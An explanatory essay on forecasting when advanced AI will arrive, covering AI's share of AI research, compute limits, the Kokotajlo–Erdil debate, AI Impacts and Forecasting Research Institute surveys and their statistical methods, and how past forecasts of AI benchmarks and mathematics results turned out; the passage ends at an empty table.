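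On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published more detail about its own research. Its agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

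OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If researchers split their requests evenly between those two types of work, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they then made monitoring 70% of their requests, the rate would rise to 63% without any improvement in the agents. The success rate could also understate improvement if researchers gave the agents harder tasks as they came to trust them.

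When AI finishes more tasks, research does not speed up by the same amount. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude had led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work since August. If that work had previously taken 26% of the total time and now took none, research and development would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Most of the gain needed to double the speed would have to come from AI's help with work that people still led.

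OpenAI's overall progress also looked less dramatic than its task figures. On the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale, its models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI had measured for leading models since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's researchers said people had still come up with most of the main ideas behind its latest models, though some who worked on pre-training had developed ideas together with an agent. One researcher doubted that people would keep their advantage for long.

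AI was probably speeding up AI research by late 2026, but the size of the effect is much less certain. One company's doubling, measured mostly with evidence that isn't public, is a weak basis for a forecast that depends on whether the next doubling comes sooner.

### Slower growth in computing power

Limits on chips could slow progress even if AI does more of the research. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander suggests that a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 could do this, especially if better methods turn out to depend on computing power more than he expected.

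In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) likewise expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which would delay their milestones unless research done by AI made up for it.

How much this matters depends on where past progress came from. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Tenobrus, who works at METR but was speaking personally, thought a very large part of the acceleration in AI research seemed to come from using computing power more efficiently rather than from having more of it.

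Forecasters who overestimate the compute used to train a model will give better methods too little credit for its abilities. Suppose two forecasters agree that effective compute is growing 12-fold a year. One thinks training compute grows sixfold and better methods contribute a factor of two, while the other thinks training compute only doubles and methods contribute a factor of six. Both expect the next thousandfold increase in effective compute to take 2.8 years. If training compute then stopped growing, the first would expect that increase to take ten years and the second 3.9.

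If better methods matter as much as the second forecaster thinks, a chip shortage is less likely to stop progress soon. It is also harder to estimate a date for AGI from the number of operations it would need, because better methods keep lowering that number. But if a chip shortage also delayed the experiments that lead to better methods, the second forecaster's 3.9 years would be too short.

METR's finding would also be a little less surprising if better methods account for a large share of progress. If their normal share is 80%, methods need to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Under Cotra's square rule, that would take about five times as much labour instead of nine times.

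Alexander points out that nobody knows how research progresses when there is far more talent than computing power. Millions of AI researchers at one company might all end up waiting for the same chips, or they might learn to work without them.

Companies or governments might also slow down on purpose. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it.

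### Kokotajlo and Erdil on an intelligence explosion

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the feedback on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in late November 2026. According to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

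Erdil traced the difference to the software-only singularity, the idea that AI could keep improving itself very quickly with a fixed supply of chips and data. Whether this can happen depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose each round of research doubles the speed at which AI can do research. If the next round needs 1.5 times as much work, it will take 0.75 times as long as the last, and progress will accelerate. If it needs 2.5 times as much work, it will take 1.25 times as long, and progress will slow down. Erdil thought there was too little evidence to give the first outcome a high probability, and put the chance of such a singularity within three years at 10% to 20%.

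Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. He expected today's weaknesses, such as needing a lot of data to learn, to disappear fairly quickly after that. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

The two agreed that the difference between their probabilities was not huge, and that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan. Modest differences in judgement can make such probabilities differ a good deal. To take invented figures, someone who gives a 75% chance that AI will automate AI research in time, and a 70% chance that an explosion would follow, arrives at 53%. Someone who says 50% and 40% arrives at 20%. Judgements about whether an explosion would follow have no track record, because nobody has yet automated AI research.

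Their predictions for 2027 were further apart. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence, while Erdil expected AI that could beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If 2029 begins without an intelligence explosion, someone who had trusted both men equally should give Erdil about 62% of the weight and Kokotajlo 38%. The test would be unfair if companies had deliberately slowed down by then, because Kokotajlo's group assumes in its forecasts that they won't.

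## How experts' timeline estimates have been compared

Most published timelines are harder to compare than those of Kokotajlo and Erdil, who debated until it was fairly clear where they disagreed. These timelines come from surveys of AI researchers, panels of selected forecasters, websites where anyone can make a forecast, and individuals who announce a date. Their medians run from 2027 to the end of the century, but much of that gap comes from differences in the questions and in how researchers combined the answers.

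### Four surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 survey, the largest of the four, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to every author they could reach from five conferences and a journal, offered $50 for participating, and got 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2,052 people responded, about 10% of those invited, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

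AI Impacts mainly asks respondents when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It tells them to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, to judge feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. It instead asks a smaller group when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which it calls full automation of labour. The table shows the year by which each combined forecast reaches 50%.

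| Survey | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | After 2120 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The estimated date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years over the next 14 months, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts had also started surveying authors from six publication venues instead of two, but authors from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the whole group, so the new respondents do not explain the change.

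Expectations for specific tasks changed much less. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 tasks moved one year earlier on average. Researchers expected AI to do most of these tasks within ten years, so they may have come to think that progress would take a tenth or a fifth less time. The same reduction would have moved the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) four to eight years earlier, but it moved 13. Some of that shift therefore probably reflects a change in how researchers thought about HLMI itself, and not just an expectation of faster progress.

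Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet in the 2023 survey, the date forecast for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks, which defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), told respondents to assume that science is not disrupted. People asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last automated, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. Some may also have estimated when machines would be adopted rather than when they would be capable of the work, despite the instructions.

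People who cite the survey usually leave out the later date, which is the one for occupations. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examined 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

### How three answers become a curve

Respondents do not draw a probability curve. Each gives three points, such as a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and colleagues then fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers:

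F(t) = (1/(Γ(k)θᵏ)) ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

F(t) is the probability of arrival within t years, k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. With only two adjustable numbers, k and θ, the curve usually can't pass through all three points. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the probability from the fitted curve was 99.98%. But the combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that matched every answer exactly.

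The method of combining the curves makes a bigger difference. For each year, Grace and colleagues take the mean of all the respondents' probabilities. The headline date is the year when this mean reaches 50%, which can differ from the median researcher's date. Suppose five researchers put the chance of full automation by some year at 1%, 2%, 5%, 90% and 95%. The mean is 39%, but the median is 5%. Adamczewski found a similar split in real answers about full automation by 2080 or 2100, with one large cluster near zero and another near certainty, so few respondents gave an answer close to the mean.

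Averaging the years instead of the probabilities works even worse. Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years. As a result, the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski prefers to take the median probability for each year and to weight the task and occupation questions equally, as two versions of the same question. The table compares the results for 2023 using Adamczewski's recalculation, which puts the date for occupations at 2110 instead of the published 2116.

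| Questions and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The mean does not reach 80% until 2843 because a minority of respondents thought full automation extremely distant or impossible. The median is not affected by how extreme those answers are. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, but is much more confident that a summary should show how far researchers disagree. In the combined data, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

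### Asking for a year or for a probability

Even the order of the question matters. AI Impacts gives half of its respondents fixed probabilities and asks for the number of years until each. The other half get fixed numbers of years and supply the probabilities. These are the median answers about HLMI in 2023, before any curve-fitting:

| Given a probability, how many years? | Given a number of years, what probability? |
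|---|---|
| 10%: 5 years | 10 years: 10% |
| 50%: 20 years | 20 years: 30% |
| 90%: 50 years | 40 years: 50% |

The typical respondent reached even odds after 20 years in one version and 40 in the other. After fitting and averaging, the figures were 17 and 34 years, which correspond to 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 gives both versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. The gap may arise because people who have little idea write down a comfortable middling number, whether they are asked for a year or a percentage.

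Wording can have far larger effects on estimates of small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when the researchers first gave examples of other unlikely events.

In the AI Impacts surveys, estimates differ more between two versions of the question than they changed over seven years of progress in AI. The trend is more trustworthy than any single date, because AI Impacts kept the wording nearly the same and repeated both versions each time. Even the longer of the two estimates in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI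 Progress* (2022) reworded many questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence, so that survey cannot simply fill the gap in the series.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same people through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes computer scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The system must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

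Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, rather than directly forecasting when it would exist. They also gave the year in which they expected this agreement, assuming it happened. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement. Assuming agreement, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

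The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and their median estimate of the chance of that is 80%. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, rather than 50%. It reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%). These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

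Letting a panel vote on whether a system qualifies avoids prolonged argument. But the forecast then includes the time it takes to persuade a majority, and panellists may be slow to agree. A footnote in the institute's article also describes the threshold differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. A system could match the 90th percentile well before it met this second threshold.

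In the first wave, in 2025, a forecast of panellists' opinions was misreported as a forecast of AI progress. Panellists considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. A reader objected that the summary did not match the question, and the institute revised it. In the corrected version, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the closest match to what had happened.

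Experts who expect 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario may mean very different things. One may be certain that exactly 23 out of a hundred will choose it, and so see no chance of a majority. Another may see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. The figure alone doesn't show which of these the experts had in mind, so it can't be used as the probability of very fast progress.

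Surveying a fixed panel more than once shows whether individuals change their minds. In both 2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Experts' average rating rose by 0.20 levels and superforecasters' by 0.39. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. These shifts were small, but in the same direction as the change in the AI Impacts dates.

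The panel's first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to uncertainty within each expert's forecast and about half to disagreement between experts. Ord's argument for broad timelines depends on both. If the two are equal, the combined variance is twice that of a typical expert's forecast, and the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4, times as large. Someone who adopts one expert's forecast therefore uses a range about 30% too narrow, even if that expert is honest about being unsure.

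### Dates that individuals have moved

Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus and change it at any time, so its estimates are updated continuously, unlike those from occasional surveys. By 2023, its median forecast for the first general AI had fallen to 2033. To qualify under that question, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, do well at answering questions and programming, and assemble a model car from instructions. A system that outperformed every office worker but couldn't control a robot would meet the expert panel's definition of AGI but not this one.

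Individuals' dates attract more attention than survey medians, and they have moved both ways.

| Forecaster | Revised | Milestone | Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's group | End of 2025 | Fully autonomous coding | 2027 (most likely year) | Early 2030s | Later |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Earlier |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | Earlier |
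| Ord | July 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 2038 | None |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | Earlier |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | Earlier |
| Lifland | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2030 | 2027 | Earlier |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Most of a decade away or more | Matches the best experts in every field by 2030 | Earlier |

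The first row overstates the change because it compares an old mode with a new median. tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* reported that the group had moved full coding automation from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence around 2034. But 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year, and the group's medians were already somewhat later when it published the scenario, according to a note added to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

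Others outside the group also became more cautious. Tportal reported that Malcolm Murray, who worked on the International AI Safety Report, told the Guardian that many people had moved their dates later over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. Within four months, Kokotajlo and Lifland were moving their dates earlier again. These reversals are a reason not to treat the medians as firm, but they are small compared with the width of Lifland's range.

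In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel cited AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason for changing position. Patel also expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. The two milestones in Patel's row differ slightly, since superintelligence usually means going well beyond the best experts. Erdil's estimates are hard to compare for the same reason. Erdil first gave a median of 2045 for automating all remote work and later gave one of 2040 for full automation, which may reflect a change of mind, a change of milestone or both.

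Other people have changed their tone without giving a new date. Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought AGI was still about a decade away, and by December was comparing new coding agents to a powerful alien tool. This was a dramatic change of opinion about programming, but Karpathy did not state a shorter AGI timeline, and it would be wrong to infer one.

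### Who answers, and who copies whom

Only 10% to 15% of the people AI Impacts invites reply, and they could differ from those who don't. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group tries to prevent this by describing the subject only vaguely in the invitation and by paying respondents. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. The group also compared respondents with non-respondents and found that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to reply. Those who did reply expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the overall date earlier.

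Another gap probably has the same effect. Portfolio notes that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 survey, because their employers publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses. These staff may hold different views. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

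A survey with more researchers from AI companies would not necessarily be more accurate. They see unreleased models, but people who expect a great deal from AI are also more likely to join these companies. More generally, Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of the field may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about its potential. A representative sample would show what AI researchers believe, but they could still be wrong.

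AI Impacts' strongest checks for bias concern estimates of extinction risk, not dates. For example, respondents who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines put the median risk at 5%, the same as the whole sample. This makes it unlikely that the figure resulted from worried researchers being more likely to respond. AI Impacts would need to publish a similar comparison of dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to rule out the same bias in those estimates.

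Metaculus shows forecasters what others have predicted, and AI Impacts' invitations link to its earlier surveys, so respondents can look up previous answers before giving their own. When many people change their predicted dates in the same months, as they did in late 2025 and again in 2026, it is hard to tell whether they are copying one another or reacting to the same new models.

Some evidence suggests that experts copy each other's timelines only to a limited extent. Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, but the timeline he gives in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, is slower than Kokotajlo's. Alexander defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts, a seemingly harder threshold, was 2030.

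Most researchers also don't seem to know how much they disagree. In 2023, 44% of those asked thought their view of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive was not much different from the typical AI researcher's, and only 10% thought it was very different. Given how far apart the answers were, many of them must have been wrong about what their colleagues believed, so they could not have copied a consensus accurately.

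### Is AI always 15 to 25 years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the familiar joke that AI is always 20 years away, using 95 timeline predictions going back to 1950. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future, and experts' predictions looked much like those of amateurs. A date that close attracts attention, but it is far enough away that few people will remember the prediction when it comes due.

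Even in their data, most predictions fell outside this window. The AI Impacts surveys fit the joke even less well. They put HLMI 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in December 2024, whereas if researchers always said "in 20 years", the date would get a year later every year. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median between 2040 and 2050 from a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013, about 27 to 37 years ahead. Later forecast dates stayed fairly close to that range as the wait got shorter, as a reasonably stable forecast should.

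The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave medians of 2050 and 2047, which were 24 and 21 years away. These could still support the suspicion that experts habitually predict advanced AI about two decades ahead, but one survey cannot show whether the predicted dates will keep moving back. If the panel's median in 2030 is 2054, again 24 years away, that suspicion will be much more plausible.

Sceptics also expect advanced AI sooner than they once did. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out that it was once bold to claim that anything like human-level AI might arrive in the first half of this century. By 2025, even sceptics often expected a wait of only 10 or 20 years. Someone with "long timelines" in 2016 and someone with "long timelines" in 2025 can therefore disagree by decades. A government that dismissed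 the early arrival of advanced AI in 2016 because sceptics thought it was far away should not rely on the label "long timelines" now, since many public projects take more than ten years.

### The estimates side by side

The definition of AGI can also make estimated dates much earlier. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22% thought this already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, so the median answer was three to five years.

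In the same poll, 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough and 66% thought it already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% held both views. These researchers evidently didn't think that needing a breakthrough meant a long wait. Alexander makes the same argument to people who consider language models a dead end.

| Source and date | Who answered | Threshold | Median |
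|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| Metaculus, 2023 | Users of the site | One system passes several tests, including assembling a model car | 2033 |
| Portfolio on AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers (not all got both questions) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |
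| Same survey | Same pool | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Expert panel | 90% of non-physical tasks in each occupation, better than the 90th percentile | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Same panel | Superforecasters | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Playtech on Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | A wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a trained person | Three to five years away |

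Different thresholds do not explain every gap. HLMI appears harder to reach than the panel's AGI because it includes physical work, covers every task instead of 90%, and must cost less than people, while the panel's AGI can cost up to five times as much as people. HLMI's median date should therefore be later, but it is eight years earlier, even though the HLMI survey took place more than a year before the panel's forecast. The panel included economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, and it was forecasting a majority vote. The institute reported the median panellist's answer, while AI Impacts averages probabilities. Any of these differences could have reversed the order, so the gap between the two dates does not measure how much opinion changed.

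Comparing people who answered exactly the same question is a fairer test of disagreement. In 2023, AI Impacts asked a group of researchers how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The 15th percentile of their answers was 7 years and the 85th was 50. They all answered in the same month, with the same definition and form of question, so clearer definitions would help but cannot remove a disagreement this large.

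Forecasts also differ for more precisely defined milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast when a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Experts disagreed among themselves about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, even though there is little room to argue about what counts as a solution. Sarma and colleagues report that in the 2025 surveys, a quarter of experts gave this at least an 81% chance and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

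AI researchers' disagreement about timelines is what one would expect if no tested theory connects training to abilities. Astronomers share a theory of gravity, so their dates for the next eclipse don't differ by decades. AI researchers know how developers train models, but have to judge for themselves which trends will last and which missing abilities matter. Their disagreement is therefore some evidence that ignorance of how models work affects forecasts, though they would still disagree about investment, regulation and robotics even with a complete theory.

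Part of the spread may reflect unstable answers rather than disagreement. Adamczewski suggests that a purist could call expert opinion undefined or unstable, since people's answers depend so heavily on how the question is asked. A researcher who would say 20 years in one format and 40 in another has no firm belief for others to disagree with. Asking the same person in both formats, some weeks apart, would help show how much of the spread is noise. AI Impacts keeps each respondent in one format to avoid confusion, so its surveys cannot measure this.

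AI Impacts does not claim that its respondents' guesses are reliable, but in its FAQ it defends asking for them partly because they can correct false claims about what researchers think. For that purpose, the spread is more useful than the median. Some researchers put high-level machine intelligence 50 or more years away and others gave it even odds within ten, so it is wrong to say either that experts agree AGI is imminent or that no serious researcher expects it soon.

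## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Surveys show how much experts disagree, but judging who was right requires knowing the outcomes. It is too early to score most forecasts of AGI. But forecasters have also predicted test scores, prizes and company revenues, and many of those results are now known.

### The first contests

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares these estimates with events up to 2023 and concludes that the researchers were about right on the overall pace. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper wrote in 2023 on the blog Planned Obsolescence that AI had progressed more slowly than expected at games and robotics, and faster at language and programming.

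Later forecasts underestimated progress. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best AI scores on MMLU and on MATH, a test made up of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. They expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it reached 68%. The best score on MATH was about 7% when the test came out. The forecasters expected it to reach 13% and considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but it reached 50%.

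Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did. A year later he forecast scores on two tests for July 2023, and the results fell near the middle of his distributions, at the 41st and 66th percentiles. Two results from one forecaster are limited evidence, but they suggest that people can correct their expectations after a bad miss. Most researchers had not yet done so. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, they expected AI to need years to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months.

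### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters debated the chance of extinction and also answered short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the 169 participants did on the first 38 questions to be resolved, out of 172. Four of those 38 were about what AI could do. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome, with the logarithmic penalty (−ln of that probability) in brackets.

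| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% (2.38) | 21.4% (1.54) |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% (2.63) | 25% (1.39) |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% (1.60) | 43.5% (0.83) |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% (3.77) | 8.6% (2.45) |

Forecasting 50% each time would have resulted in a penalty of 0.69, so both groups did badly. The superforecasters did much worse than the experts on the olympiad question, even though their 2.3% and the experts' 8.6% may both sound like "very unlikely". Without a gold-standard result, the superforecasters' penalty would have been 0.02 and the experts' 0.09. The superforecasters would need about 20 similar questions on which the event didn't happen to offset their larger penalty on this one.

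A reader who had trusted the two groups equally would give the experts 79% of the weight after the olympiad result, since 8.6/(8.6 + 2.3) = 0.79. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this is valid only if the outcomes were unrelated. The same advances in language models helped raise all four scores, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The experts' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 60 times the true amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. So the two groups did not underestimate AI simply because they expected little from technology in general.

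Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not beat the trend rule.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest asked 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and its newsletter, what would happen in 2025. Most of those who worked in AI had five years' experience or less, and half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the outcomes.

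| Measure | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; expert reference = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with known answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
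| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The match on FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced while the survey was open that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered later gave much higher forecasts. These forecasters predicted further progress well once they had seen o3's score.

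Some respondents based their Cybench forecasts on how hard the test seemed instead of extending the trend in past scores. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. Respondents gave a 60% chance for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings.

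Cotra came third out of the 421, but even she expected revenue of only about $17 billion. She writes on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high for test scores and much too low for revenue, the opposite of the errors people usually expect from AI enthusiasts.

In January 2026 Cotra published ten more predictions about what AI would manage by the end of the year. She gave five tasks an 80% chance and five a 20% chance. By mid-August AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at the 2026 olympiad, as she had expected. She thought the mathematics it had produced also beat one of her 20% predictions "in spirit", though perhaps it had not written papers good enough to publish. No AI had organised a wedding for a hundred guests, and it was unclear whether one could manage a child's birthday party. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she estimates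 that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She also notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

### Mathematics

The largest miss on record is about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd recounts that the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected this in about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, AI did in less than two years what researchers had expected to take 29. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics.

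Other forecasters came closer but still expected a longer wait. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, such a problem by 2040. Todd gave it only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. As late as June 2026, the median forecast from the 17 people who had answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, with about a one in four chance before 2030. That question sets a higher bar, since the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof, but peer review would not normally add nine years.

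Models began producing new ideas almost as soon as they had mastered hard questions with known answers. FrontierMath scores rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026, the same month as the Navier–Stokes result. Many forecasters had sensibly been more cautious, because gifted students solve olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without result. Todd likewise expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

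A few people did foresee such rapid progress. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". One correct forecast is weak evidence of Schmidt's skill, because when enough people make bold predictions, someone will usually be right.

### Which forecasters came closest

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

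| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
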